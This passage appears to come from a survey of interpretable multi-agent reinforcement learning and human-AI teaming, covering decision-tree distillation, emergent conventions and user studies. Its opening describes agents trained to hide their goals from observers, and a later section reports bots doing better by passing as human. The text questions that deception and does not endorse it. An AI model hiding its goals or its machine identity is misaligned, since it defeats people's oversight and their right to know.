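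In the first test, an agent called Alice moved around a five-by-five grid with possible goals in the two top corners. With a positive β, Alice's first move revealed the goal. With a negative β, Alice went up for as long as possible before turning towards the goal, which took no longer. A second agent, Bob, had to infer the goal by watching Alice, and took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it.

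In the second test, each agent needed a key to open a door. Alice could pick up a key for one particular door, or hide the goal by taking a longer route to a master key that opened both. Bob started closer to the doors. When Alice went straight for the key to one door, Bob saw which door it was for and beat or tied Alice almost every time. With a negative β, Alice learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs. In those runs, Bob beat or tied Alice much less than half the time.

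This method needs no model of the observer, which helps when the observer is unknown, but it ignores what the actions mean to people. An agent that always began by stepping away from its goal would reveal just as much about that goal as one that always stepped toward it. Another program could learn this pattern, but a person watching would think the agent was heading somewhere else.

Reading the policy wouldn't necessarily reveal a hidden goal either. Alice's strategy in the first test amounts to "go up to the top row, then turn toward the goal", which is easy to understand. But Bob could have read the whole rule and still not known which corner to head for, because the goal is an input to the rule.

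Hiding a goal can also protect someone's privacy, such as Leo's when a guest is in the room. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) describes a way to plan movements that takes several observers into account, which might let a robot show Ana where it is going without revealing this to the guest.

### When others can read the rule

A driverless car that always brakes for anyone who cuts in will keep losing its place once other drivers know the rule. They could learn it from a published decision tree or from a week of commuting, so keeping the policy secret would only delay the problem.

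Some rules are safe to publish. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move at random with equal probability loses nothing by announcing this rule, because every reply does equally well against it. The opponent must only be kept from seeing each pick in advance. A player who always plays rock, or follows a pattern, loses badly once an opponent knows the rule.

Publishing a rule can make cooperation possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 point each.

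The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that this changes if each player submits a program that can read the other's program. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. But the cooperation is fragile, because one extra space in either program would make the two differ, and both would defect.

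Caspar Oesterheld published a more robust version in 2019. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise, it simulates what the other program would do against it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on, until one cooperates without simulating, on average at the twentieth program in the chain. Each earlier program in the chain then copies that cooperation. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates only 5% of the time, so its average payoff is 0.95 instead of 1.

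Simulating a program does not require understanding it, so two opaque networks could in principle cooperate this way if each could run a copy of the other and knew that the copy matched the program in use. A human partner cannot take part on equal terms, because people can't submit a readable copy of their intentions. But a person who knows that a machine rewards cooperation and punishes defection has a reason to cooperate if the two will meet again.

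### Telling people that their partner is a bot

People may not give a machine the chance to show that it cooperates. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma online. About half played with another person and half with a bot running S++, a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection. Roughly half of each group were told correctly whether their partner was a human or a bot, and the rest were told the opposite.

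Participants cooperated 46% of the time with bots and 41% with people, averaged over what they believed about their partner. Bots that passed as human did best, mainly because cooperation between people declined over the game while the bots kept it steady. Believing that the partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, or five rounds out of 50, which cancelled the bots' advantage. This effect was not significant in the first round but was in the second and third, even when the partner had cooperated so far. Participants who cooperated more also tended to earn more, so their prejudice against bots probably cost them money.

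The researchers told another 190 people that their partner was a bot, but that players seemed to do better if they treated it like a human. This made essentially no difference. The message did not explain the advice or describe the bot's strategy, so the experiment measured the effect of disclosure without explanation. Participants might have behaved differently if they had read "this bot will cooperate if you do, and will retaliate if you keep defecting". Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues suggest testing descriptions of what bots can do.

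They also ask whether people might agree to let machines pass as human for the sake of better results. A bot can't ask for permission at the time without revealing that it is a bot, so people would have to accept a general policy in advance. Brent Mittelstadt, an ethicist at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nature Middle East (2019) that he hoped society would "default to a right to know in most situations". EU law now largely recognises such a right. A ten-point loss of cooperation in an online game is a weak argument for deceiving people, especially when nobody has shown that describing the bot better would fail to restore that cooperation.

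Later experiments support the basic finding but suggest a different cause. In 2021 Jurgis Karpus and colleagues had about 2,000 people play one-round games with a human or an AI system. Participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person, but they cooperated with it less. They seem to have been willing to exploit a machine that they expected to cooperate. If so, advertising a machine's good intentions could make matters worse, while advertising that it retaliates might help. In 2025 the same group reported that people in the United States cooperated less with AI than with humans, but that people in Japan treated the two about equally. One-round games give a bot no chance to reward or punish anyone, so these were not exact replications, but they suggest that how much disclosure reduces cooperation depends on where a bot is used.

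## What changes when several agents must be understood together?

A hospital with three delivery robots could give each one a decision tree with 16 leaves and print the trees. A nurse could follow any single decision in about four tests. Seeing what the robots will do together is much harder, because each robot is at one leaf of its own tree at any moment. Three trees have up to 16³ = 4,096 combinations of leaves, and seven have up to 268 million. Many of these combinations never occur, but the trees don't show which ones.

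Whether an agent's rule is good also depends on the rules the other agents follow. Suppose a nurse calls for help and one of two robots has to go. "Stay if the other robot is nearer" works well if both robots follow it. If the nearer robot instead follows the rule "stay if carrying medicine", both may stay, although each rule looks sensible by itself. Crespi, Custode and Iacca likewise argue in *Towards interpretable policies in multi-agent reinforcement learning tasks* that, for safety, people have to inspect each agent and also understand how the agents behave collectively. They evolved a decision tree for each member of a team in a simulated battle, and the teams wiped out their opponents in up to 98% of games, though the opponents moved at random. They also tried giving the whole team a single tree. People then have much less to read, but the agents can still be at different leaves, so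 there are just as many combinations of leaves to understand.

### Distilling a team

The simplest way to get trees for a team is to distil each agent separately, which *MAVIPER* calls IVIPER. One agent's current tree plays while trained networks control all the others, and this is repeated for each agent. Otherwise IVIPER works like single-agent VIPER, including the extra weight for states where a mistake would do a lot of harm.

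Training each tree alongside the other agents' networks works if only one agent needs a readable policy, or if the agents don't need to coordinate. Otherwise the training doesn't match the final team, in which each tree works alongside other trees. Suppose the team earns 10 if at least one robot answers the nurse's call and 0 if neither does, and both networks always answer. IVIPER calculates the effect of one robot's mistake with the other robot's network still answering, so the mistake reduces the team's reward by 10 − 10 = 0. The state gets no weight for either robot, so neither tree learns to answer, and the call may go unanswered.

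The second algorithm, MAVIPER, trains the trees together:

1. The current trees control all the agents, and the networks label the right action for each.
2. For each agent, the program works out how much its worst mistake would cost, averaged over everything the other agents might do.
3. The trees grow in turn, one level at a time. Before adding a test, the program predicts what every agent's finished tree would do in each recorded state. It drops the states where too few of them would act correctly.
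4. At the end, the program keeps the set of trees that performed best as a team.

In the example, the penalty for a mistake is 0 if the other robot goes and 10 if it stays. If both cases count equally, the state now has a weight of 5. The third step reflects that one correct action may achieve little if the rest of the team gets it wrong.

In a game called physical deception, two defenders have to cover two targets at the same time, while an adversary tries to reach the real one without knowing which it is. In IVIPER's trees, both defenders relied mostly on the position of the real target. Either tree might look fine alone, and a reader would have to compare the two to notice that the decoy was probably unguarded. An unguarded decoy also helps the adversary work out which target is real. MAVIPER's trees usually divided the targets between the defenders. Against a range of adversaries, MAVIPER's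 defenders succeeded about 77% of the time and IVIPER's 33%.

In *RGMDT*, Chen, Mei and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect with another method that grows each agent's tree in response to the others. Without this step, the average reward fell from 41.95 to 16.29 and the team no longer completed its task. However, their trees test weighted sums of features, which are harder to read than single features.

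### Coordination at lower cost

MAVIPER is slow because it keeps predicting what unfinished trees will do. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (Chen, Milani and colleagues, 2025) introduced HYDRAVIPER, which coordinates the training data instead. It weights each state by the value of the team's best joint action minus the value of its worst. For the nurse's call, the weight is 10 − 0 = 10. All the agents on a team learn from the same weighted states, but each tree can then grow independently.

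HYDRAVIPER also plays fewer simulated games. It limits the number of games in early rounds, when the trees are still poor, and saves some of the budget for later. After 100 rounds, it tries each of the 100 candidate sets of trees a few times, then uses most of the remaining test games on the most promising sets.

Chen and colleagues tested it on physical deception and on cooperative navigation, in which three agents must cover three targets without colliding. They also simulated traffic lights at three junctions in Cologne, with 4,494 vehicles in the morning rush hour, and at seven junctions in Ingolstadt, with 3,031 vehicles in the afternoon. All the trees had a maximum depth of four, and therefore at most 16 leaves.

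| Task and measure | Network | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER | MAVIPER's running time | HYDRAVIPER's running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, penalty (lower is better) | 122.7 | 160.9 | 144.4 | 144.5 | 5.9 hours | 3 minutes |
| Deception, reward (higher is better) | 8.2 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 3.3 hours | 20 minutes |
| Cologne, queue length (lower is better) | 18.9 | 22.1 | 25.9 | 16.7 | 10.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
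| Ingolstadt, queue length (lower is better) | 23.0 | 21.5 | 24.3 | 19.8 | 14.5 hours | 3.1 hours |

HYDRAVIPER matched MAVIPER on the first two tasks and had the shortest average queues on the other two. On those two, its trees also did better than the networks they imitated. The 95% confidence intervals overlap for the three kinds of tree in deception, and for HYDRAVIPER and the network in Cologne, so those differences may be due to chance. Running time fell by 64% in Cologne, 79% in Ingolstadt and 90% in deception. The three-minute running time for navigation may be a mistake, because a version that played only a fifth as many games took almost as long.

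With a tenth of the games, training took about half an hour for Cologne, where the queue was 18.8, and 1.8 hours for Ingolstadt, where it was 21.9. Finding the worst joint action in Ingolstadt means checking 1,944 combinations. Splitting the junctions into groups of three and four neighbours reduced this to at most 72 per group and cut training time by another 20%, without making the queues longer.

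Chen and colleagues evaluate the trees by their performance and by the resources needed to produce them. Neither measure shows whether a traffic engineer could read seven trees and predict where a queue would form. Even after reading all seven, the engineer might need to run a simulation to find out.

### Discovered concepts

Coordination is harder to explain when each agent sees only part of the scene, because an agent's action may depend on something it saw earlier or on what a teammate sees. *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training networks to make decisions through a small set of concepts that nobody defines in advance. In the main version, each agent turns what it has seen and done into 16 numbers between 0 and 1, each measuring how strongly one concept is present.

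Two training goals keep the concepts informative. One network is trained to reconstruct an agent's own observation from its concepts, and another to reconstruct the whole scene from all the agents' concepts. The program then weights each concept by its relevance to the overall situation and by how it combines with teammates' concepts, and a weighted sum gives the value of each action. An agent's own concepts therefore cannot fully explain its choice.

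Once training was finished, Sun and colleagues named the concepts. They measured which part of the observation each concept helped most to reconstruct, then matched every part to one concept. In a battle from the video game *StarCraft II*, with three agents against five enemies, this named 11 of the 16 concepts. The names included "Enemy unit 1 tracking", "Self-state" and "Movement direction".

The researchers then fixed one concept at a time at 0 or 1 and played ten games with each setting. The unaltered team won all ten.

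| Concept | Games won with it fixed at 0 | Games won with it fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy unit 3 tracking | 0 | 3 |
| Self-state | 0 | 6 |
| Enemy unit 1 tracking | 1 | 2 |
| Enemy unit 5 tracking | 7 | 8 |
| Teammate 2 monitoring | 9 | 9 |

These results show that the concepts affect what the team does, but the names could still be wrong, because the team would also have lost if "Enemy unit 3 tracking" represented something else that mattered. One full game gives better evidence for the names. In it, the concept for enemy 1 weakened as that enemy moved away, strengthened as it came back, and dropped sharply when it died. But this is only one concept in one game, and it could represent something else that changes when an enemy comes close.

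The names are also much simpler than what they describe. Each concept has a strength and a list of 16 numbers, which change with the situation even when the strength is fixed. A reader who sees that "Enemy unit 3 tracking" is high can't tell whether the agent will attack that enemy or run away from it. For now, the concepts are mainly useful to their designers, who have the tools to probe them. Sun and colleagues report no test with other people. One possible test would be to show players the names and strengths and ask them what each agent will do next, including in scenes where an enemy has been moved.

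Designers may have to leave a lot out when they explain several agents to non-experts. In *MIXRTs*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) trained soft decision trees with memory to play *StarCraft II*. Twenty people rated how helpful it was to see each agent's share of the credit for the team's result next to pictures from the game. The average rating was 4.0 out of 5, compared with 3.3 and 3.0 for two network-based methods. The researchers showed only the credit because they thought non-experts would find the large number of features frustrating, so the ratings are weak evidence of whether people could understand the trees.

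### Summaries and questions about a team

People can look at a summary of what the team does instead of reading every policy. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) describes a program that produces such summaries for agents that act on their own observations without a shared clock. The program lists the tasks each agent completed, in order, and merges the lists into one diagram. A task that two agents did together appears once, with both their names. An arrow from one task to another means that the first came earlier. If robot 1 puts out a fire and robot 2 clears a path before they rescue a victim together, the diagram has arrows from the fire and from the path to the rescue, but none between the fire and the path, because nobody knows which came first.

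In the first user study, 20 people compared these summaries with separate flow charts for each agent. The summaries listed who did which task and which tasks had to come first, for the three most common plans in 100 simulated runs. The flow charts highlighted each agent's most likely sequence of tasks, which can mislead readers about what the agents do together. Suppose robot 1 goes to room A and robot 2 to room B in 35% of runs, they do the reverse in 40%, and both go to A in 25%. Room A is each robot's most likely choice, so both charts highlight it, even though both robots going there is the least common outcome.

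Participants, recruited through university mailing lists, used each method to answer six questions about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always came before another. The average score was 4.25 with the new summaries and 3.1 with the flow charts. People took about as long with either method. They rated the new summaries as more complete, but the other six ratings, which included understanding, satisfaction and trust, did not differ significantly. With seven ratings compared, the one difference among them could easily be due to chance.

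The second study tested answers to questions such as these:

- **When** do robots 2 and 4 do task C? "Task A must be completed. Task B may also need to be completed."
- **Why don't** they do task C when only task A is complete? "Task B may need to be completed."
- **What** do the robots do after task C? "They complete tasks D and E, and may complete task B."

For the first question, the program looks for the shortest set of conditions that separates the points in the simulated runs where robots 2 and 4 did task C from the points where they didn't. "May" marks a task whose order relative to C is unknown. The answers used for comparison came from each agent's flow chart and never included "may".

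Twenty-one people used both kinds of answer to predict the behaviour of four robots in a search-and-rescue scene. They did significantly better with the new answers on all three types of question and rated the new answers higher on all seven scales. The added "may" conditions did not slow participants down. The improvements were very large, perhaps partly because the older answers left out information needed for the predictions.

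Both methods explain post hoc what happened in the runs. "Task A must be completed" means that A came before C in every run, which could be a habit of the robots rather than a requirement. The methods may also help less with bigger teams. With nine agents and seven search-and-rescue tasks, all 100 runs produced different diagrams, so the three most common plans would cover only 3% of them. In a warehouse with four agents and 19 tasks, the answer to a "when" question listed 153 conditions, all worded with "may".

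### Arbitrary conventions

Agents that train together can also develop signals that nobody designed. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and help each other with hints about colours and numbers. Two agents that have only played each other might settle on the rule that a hint about red means "play your oldest card", while another pair might use blue for this. A newcomer who takes the hint literally will look for red cards. One agent's policy contains only half of the convention. A reader can easily follow the rule "if the partner hints red, play the oldest card", but can't tell why it works without knowing when the partner gives that hint.

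In 2020 Hengyuan Hu and colleagues illustrated the problem with a simpler game. Two players each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, they get 1 point for any of nine identical levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and get 1 point every time. If they play with agents from another training run, which may have settled on any of the nine, they match one time in nine and average 0.11 points.

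A training method called other-play shuffles the names of the nine identical levers separately for each player. Agreeing on "lever 4" no longer helps, because that name can refer to a different lever for each player. The tenth lever is the only one both can identify, so the agents learn to choose it and get a reward of 0.9 with any partner trained the same way. A newcomer who had never met them could work out the same choice.

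Other-play requires someone to specify which things are interchangeable. This is easy for the colours in Hanabi but harder for hospital corridors, since no two are exactly alike. Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues published in 2021, doesn't need such a list. During training, an agent interprets its partner's earlier moves as if the partner had chosen them at random. A hint about red then shows which cards are red and nothing more, so the agents cannot develop a secret meaning for it. They can still learn to give hints that are useful when taken literally.

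Avoiding conventions has a drawback, as the difference between 1 and 0.9 shows. If a hospital's robots flash their lights twice to claim a lift, it may be better to keep the signal and put up a notice explaining it. But somebody first has to discover what the flashes mean, and the signal may change when the robots are retrained.

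## Do people do better with an agent they can read?

A notice explaining the robots' flashing lights is worth putting up only if staff work better with the robots after reading it. Researchers have tested questions like this, mostly with games, and measured four things that are easy to confuse. Understanding is how well a person can say what the agent is doing and why, or predict what it will do next. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the agent. Preference is which partner the person would rather have. Joint performance is what the two achieve together, such as a score or a finishing time.

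People's understanding of a robot, their trust in it, their willingness to work with it and the amount they get done can change in different ways. A nurse may understand a robot completely and still not want to work with it because it is slow. Another may trust a robot more because it displays its reasons, yet get less done because reading them takes time.

### Situation awareness in Minecraft

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2021), Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues ran two experiments in Minecraft in which a person and a robot had to build a four-level house from 89 parts. The robot could gather materials and make some of the parts, but only the person could build. Two small decision trees controlled the robot, each two levels deep with four leaves. One inferred what the person was doing, and the other used that result to choose the robot's action. The researchers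 wrote the trees by hand and adjusted them after a pilot study with 30 people, so the robot did not learn from reward.

The first experiment measured situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, why, and what will happen next. The usual test interrupts a simulation, blanks the screen and asks factual questions. Forty-eight people each watched about ten minutes of play under three conditions, with a break for questions every two minutes. The conditions were no explanation, a status line showing a short phrase taken from the leaf the robot had reached, and the trees themselves with the active branch highlighted. The table compares the two kinds of explanation with none.

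| Level of awareness | What the questions covered | Status line | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What the person and the robot were doing | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| Comprehension | What the robot could do and which facts its rule used | Better | Better |
| Projection | What the robot would do next, or if the situation changed | No significant gain | Better |

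Everyone could already see the game from both the player's and the robot's point of view, which is probably why the explanations didn't improve perception. The comprehension result is less impressive than it looks, because some of the questions were about the facts that the robot's rule uses, and the tree lists those facts. Predicting the robot's next action is a better test of understanding, and only the tree clearly helped with that. However, the participants had nothing to do but watch, and each tree had only four leaves.

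### Explanations that compete for attention

In the second experiment, 30 people each built the house once alone and then three times with the robot, once with each kind of explanation and once with none. All of them had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. The researchers told them they were working with three different robots, although the program was the same each time. Half of the participants saw information about both trees, and the other half saw information only about the tree that determined the robot's actions.

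The solo building times fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 13 slower builders novices and the 17 faster ones experts. Novices finished the house sooner with the status line than with either the tree or no explanation. They were not significantly faster with the tree than with no explanation. Experts took longer with explanations than without them, and longer when the display covered both trees instead of one.

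Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts could already anticipate a robot designed to be cooperative, so the display distracted them more than it helped. That fits the results, but nobody recorded where the experts were looking. The evidence is also thin, because the researchers split the players only after looking at the data, the groups were small, and the experts' slowdown barely passed the usual threshold for significance. They did base the split on solo times, which the explanations could not have affected. Someone should repeat the experiment with the groups fixed in advance.

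The participants' opinions of the robot did not match their finishing times. Experts and novices alike rated the robot that showed its tree as more intelligent, closer to them and a better teammate than the robot that showed nothing. Those who saw only the tree that chose the robot's actions also trusted it more. The robot was otherwise the same, and showing the tree had not made anyone significantly faster. With questionnaires alone, the researchers would have concluded that decision trees were the best explanation for everybody.

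### Explanations before a takeover

Someone who studies an explanation before the work starts doesn't have to read it while acting. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, apply this to people who supervise an agent and can take over from it, like the driver of a partly automated car. In their model, each takeover has a cost c and lasts for h steps. Suppose that over the next h steps the agent would earn a reward of 5 and the person would earn 8. Ignoring what happens afterwards, taking over is worthwhile if c is 2 but not if c is 4. The driver doesn't know these numbers and has to judge from experience where the agent does badly.

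A program provides some of that experience by selecting a few recorded episodes for the person to watch. For each of many possible sets of episodes, it trains a small model to imitate the agent from those episodes alone, then measures how well the model predicts the agent's actions in other episodes. The program keeps the high-scoring sets, mixes their episodes to make new sets, and repeats. The idea is that episodes that help a model predict the agent's actions may also help a person predict them.

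The researchers tested the method with a simulated car on a four-lane road. The car drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane a crude policy made it repeat one action, either speeding up or slowing down. Each of 160 people watched a five-episode summary with either a high or a low score. They then saw ten pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take control. Five of the pairs had a right answer, and people who had watched a high-scoring summary did better on them (p = 0.02).

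The experiment had no group without a summary, so the good summaries may have helped people or the poor ones may have misled them. Participants also had to choose one scene from every pair, so the test could not detect people who would take over too often. None of the participants drove during the experiment. A pilot study had already shown that a crash in a summary can mislead people, who tended to match that summary with an agent that crashed, regardless of the agents' speeds and lane changes.

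### Reading and editing a partner in Overcooked

In 2024 Paleja, Chang and colleagues, a partly different team from before, returned to the question with trees that had learned from reward. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* reports their study, in which 50 people played four rounds of a version of Overcooked in each of two kitchens. In Forced Coordination, neither chef could finish a soup alone. In Optional Collaboration, each chef could work alone, but a soup that mixed onions and tomatoes earned 50 points instead of 30, and the chefs could make mixed soups more easily by passing ingredients across a counter. The researchers asked participants to aim for the best possible score in the last round. They also made both chefs move at the same time so that the computer could not win points through speed.

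Ten people were in each of five groups.

| Group | Partner | Between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Decision tree | The person could change the tree |
| Retraining | Decision tree | The agent trained for five minutes, using the person's recent play, and the person saw the resulting tree |
| Viewing | Decision tree that stayed the same | The person saw the tree |
| Hidden tree | The same tree as in the viewing group | The person saw a page with no information about the partner |
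| Network | Neural network that stayed the same | The person saw a page with no information about the partner |

The trees used 13 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a chef was holding an onion. Each leaf gave probabilities for whole jobs, such as fetching an onion, and a separate planner worked out the steps. Each tree had 256 leaves during training, but a pruning program removed every branch that the agent could never reach. This left two leaves in the tree for Forced Coordination and three in the tree for Optional Collaboration.

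The viewing and hidden-tree groups provide the cleanest test of readability because they had exactly the same partner. People who saw the tree did not score measurably higher. With ten people in each group, though, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. There was also little to learn from these trees. Most people could probably work out a two-leaf policy by watching it for a round, and since each leaf picks a job at random, even a careful reader could not be sure what the agent would do next.

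Editing helped in one of the kitchens, Optional Collaboration. In the last round there, people who had edited the tree scored significantly higher than people who had only viewed it. The editing and retraining groups also improved significantly from the first round to the last. In Forced Coordination, no group improved significantly. The editors' scores dropped after the first round and recovered later, and by the third and fourth rounds several editors had beaten the best score in the network group.

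The gain from editing can't be credited to understanding alone, because editors could expand the tree to 16 leaves, while viewers had to keep a partner with three. An editor who added a rule for tomatoes had a more capable partner, and would probably have scored higher even after forgetting the rule. The result does show that people can repair a weak policy when they can read it, which they cannot do by adjusting a network's weights.

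In Optional Collaboration, people who were familiar with decision trees improved more from round to round. Usability scores for the editing screen averaged 58, with a standard deviation of 28, and ranged from below 35 to above 75. If a hospital gave its nurses such a screen, a few might improve the robot while others made it worse, and each nurse's edits would affect everyone on the ward.

### Unequal partners

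The network group did best overall. In Forced Coordination, its best scores were significantly higher than those of all four tree groups. In Optional Collaboration, they were significantly higher than those of every group except the editors. It would be wrong to conclude from this that readable partners are worse for people, because the network was already a much better player before anyone met it. These are the average scores of each policy with the computer partner from its training:

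| Kitchen | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 315 | 403 |
| Optional Collaboration | 171 | 295 |

The network was 28% ahead in one kitchen and 72% ahead in the other. The tree had also trained with only one other agent, while the network had trained with 96 partners, which were early, middle and late versions of 32 agents. The network therefore had practice with both beginners and good players, which probably helps an agent cope with a person it has never met. Because the groups differed in whether the partner was readable, how skilled it was and how varied its training had been, the scores can't show how much each difference mattered.

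A fairer experiment would train the tree and the network with the same 96 partners. The researchers could then stop the network's training early, when it scored about as well as the tree, and test both policies with people. The original comparison still helps an engineer choosing between these two policies, since it showed that the network was the better choice for the score, at least for people who weren't going to edit the tree.

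The ratings differed less than the scores did. Paleja and colleagues found no significant difference, in either kitchen, between people's ratings of the network and of the tree they had edited. In Optional Collaboration, people who had edited the tree found their partner easier to work with than did people who started with the same tree but never saw it. They may have liked having some control, or just having a better partner, since people generally rated higher-scoring partners more highly.

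None of the groups came close to what was possible in Optional Collaboration. Two simple hand-written programs scored 408 when they shared ingredients, while two that worked separately scored 306. The network scored 295 in training, close to the score for working separately, which suggests that it had mostly learned to work alone. Paleja and colleagues think this happened because about a third of its training partners acted at random and could not be relied on. Comparing the human teams with the programs is a little unfair to the human teams, because the team that scored 408 had no human player.

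The researchers also describe how rigid a learned partner can be. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, they tried one of the agents published by Carroll and colleagues. When the human put onions on the central counter for the agent to pick up, the agent stood still for about 80% of the remaining time, and the team scored 0. When the human gave up on this plan and walked round the ring as the agent did, the team scored 40. With a printed policy, the player might have seen this problem sooner, but the agent would have been no better at using the counter.

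### Scores and preferences in Hanabi

Researchers have also tested how people play with AI partners in Hanabi, a card game of hints with a perfect score of 25. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues asked 29 people to play three games with each of two partners, without telling them which was which. One was SmartBot, a program of hand-written rules. The other was a neural network trained with other-play, the method meant to prevent private conventions. The researchers expected people to score higher with the network and to prefer it.

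The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better, felt that it understood them better and thought it was the better player. Only the ratings of mental workload did not clearly favor either agent. Some people found the network undemanding because they had stopped trying to work with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

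Even people who did much better with the network preferred SmartBot. Three participants scored 24 in at least one game with the network, and all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. The table shows their total scores over three games, out of 75.

| Participant | With the network | With SmartBot |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57 | 28 |
| 19 | 68 | 48 |
| 20 | 70 | 35 |

The 19 people who considered themselves experienced judged the network most harshly, while the 10 novices rated the two partners about equally. Experienced players expect a hint to mean something in particular, so they notice when a partner ignores it. The network also still had some private conventions despite its training. Siu and colleagues mention that some agents trained this way use a hint about colour to signal that they will discard their fifth card.

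This experiment did not test transparency, because nobody saw SmartBot's rules, though it is sometimes relevant to arguments for transparent policies. People liked a partner whose behaviour they could follow. SmartBot's rules include common human conventions, which is probably why people could follow what it did. Hand-written rules that nobody would expect might have been just as unpopular as the network.

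A larger experiment supports this reading. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people each play with two of eight agents. Participants rated some of the learned partners higher for teamwork than the rule-based ones. These partners were networks trained with off-belief learning, which interpret hints literally. They are as opaque as any other network, but a person can make sense of what they do. The other-play network again got poor ratings, this time about the same as SmartBot's.

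Team scores predicted these ratings only weakly. The correlation was 0.35, so scores accounted for about 12% of the variation in ratings. One of the eight agents played at random, and everyone disliked it. Without that agent, the correlation fell to 0.20, and scores accounted for about 4% of the variation.

Obvious mistakes seemed to matter more than the final score suggests. Participants could press a button whenever they found their partner's last move questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent already had enough information to determine that the card could not be played. Siu and colleagues estimate from a regression that if the rate at which an agent throws away cards it can identify as playable rises by one percentage point, its teamwork rating falls by 9 points out of 35. That figure needs some caution because a full percentage point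 is twice the range the estimate is based on. Apart from the random agent, every agent made this mistake in at most 0.5% of its moves when playing with other programs.

In the most recent Hanabi experiment, reported in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues had 94 students play two games each with a person, a rule-based program and a learned program. Their main purpose was to develop better questionnaires. One measures how cooperative a partner seemed, with items such as "I had the feeling that the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve." The other measures whether people felt part of a team, with separate questions about their own contribution and their partner's. Over three studies with 409 people in total, the questionnaires distinguished better partners from worse ones.

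Separate questionnaires should make it easier to see why people dislike a partner, but this experiment cannot show whether people prefer a rule-based partner to a learned one. The learned program had trained only with the rule-based one, which probably made it a poor partner for people. Participants also found out whether their partner was human after the games but before they filled in the questionnaires. Since people cooperate less with a partner they believe is a bot, knowing this may have affected their ratings too.

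### A readable rule taken from a network

The people in these games were the agent's partners. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studied people who were subject to an agent's decisions. Four players shared a pool of 200 flowers, the most it could hold, and in each round a manager divided flowers from the pool among them. Each player kept some and returned the rest, and the number of returned flowers grew by 40% before they went back into the pool.

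If the manager hands out all 200 flowers and everyone keeps 29%, the remaining 142 or so grow back to about 200, and the game can go on indefinitely. If everyone keeps half, the pool shrinks to 140 after one round, 98 after two, and almost nothing after 15. But each player earns more in the short run by keeping everything and letting the others refill the pool.

In the first experiment, 640 people played in groups of four, with 40 groups for each of four managers. One manager divided the flowers equally. Only 5% of its games lasted the full 40 rounds, because people could keep everything without losing their share. Another gave each player a share in proportion to what that player had just returned. At least one player was still active at the end of 60% of its games, but never all four, because anyone who returned nothing got nothing in the next round and could not recover. A mixture of the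 two kept all four players in 30% of games. The last manager was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the players' total earnings. It was trained with simulated players, which were networks trained to imitate people. With this manager, 65% of games lasted to the end, and more than half of those still had all four players. The players also earned more in total than under any other manager, and their earnings were more equal than under the proportional one.

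Koster and colleagues then looked at what the network was doing. It divided the flowers more equally when the pool was full. When players returned nothing, it usually cut them off for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. The researchers turned the main pattern into a formula. If the pool holds R flowers, player i receives

w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (player i's share of the last returns), where w = (R/200)²²

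The first part is an equal split, and the second part rewards people who returned more. The exponent of 22 came from trying many values on the simulated players. This exponent makes the rule much stricter than it sounds, as the table shows for a player who returned nothing in the last round.

| Flowers in the pool | Part divided equally | Flowers for a player who returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 50 |
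| 190 | 32% | 15.4 |
| 180 | 10% | 4.4 |
| 150 | 0.2% | 0.07 |

The second experiment compared this rule with the network and the proportional manager, again with 40 groups each. Players earned more under either the rule or the network than under the proportional manager, and earnings did not differ significantly between the rule and the network. Earnings were most equal under the rule. In the third experiment, the researchers retrained the network on much more data and compared it with the rule, using 80 groups for each. Players earned significantly more in total under the retrained network, but earnings were still more equal under the rule.

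The players preferred the rule to the network, judging it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play with it again. This is some of the best evidence that a readable policy can compete with an opaque one among real people, since the rule did about as well as the first network and only slightly worse than the second. It is also a good example of using a network to discover a policy without deploying the network itself.

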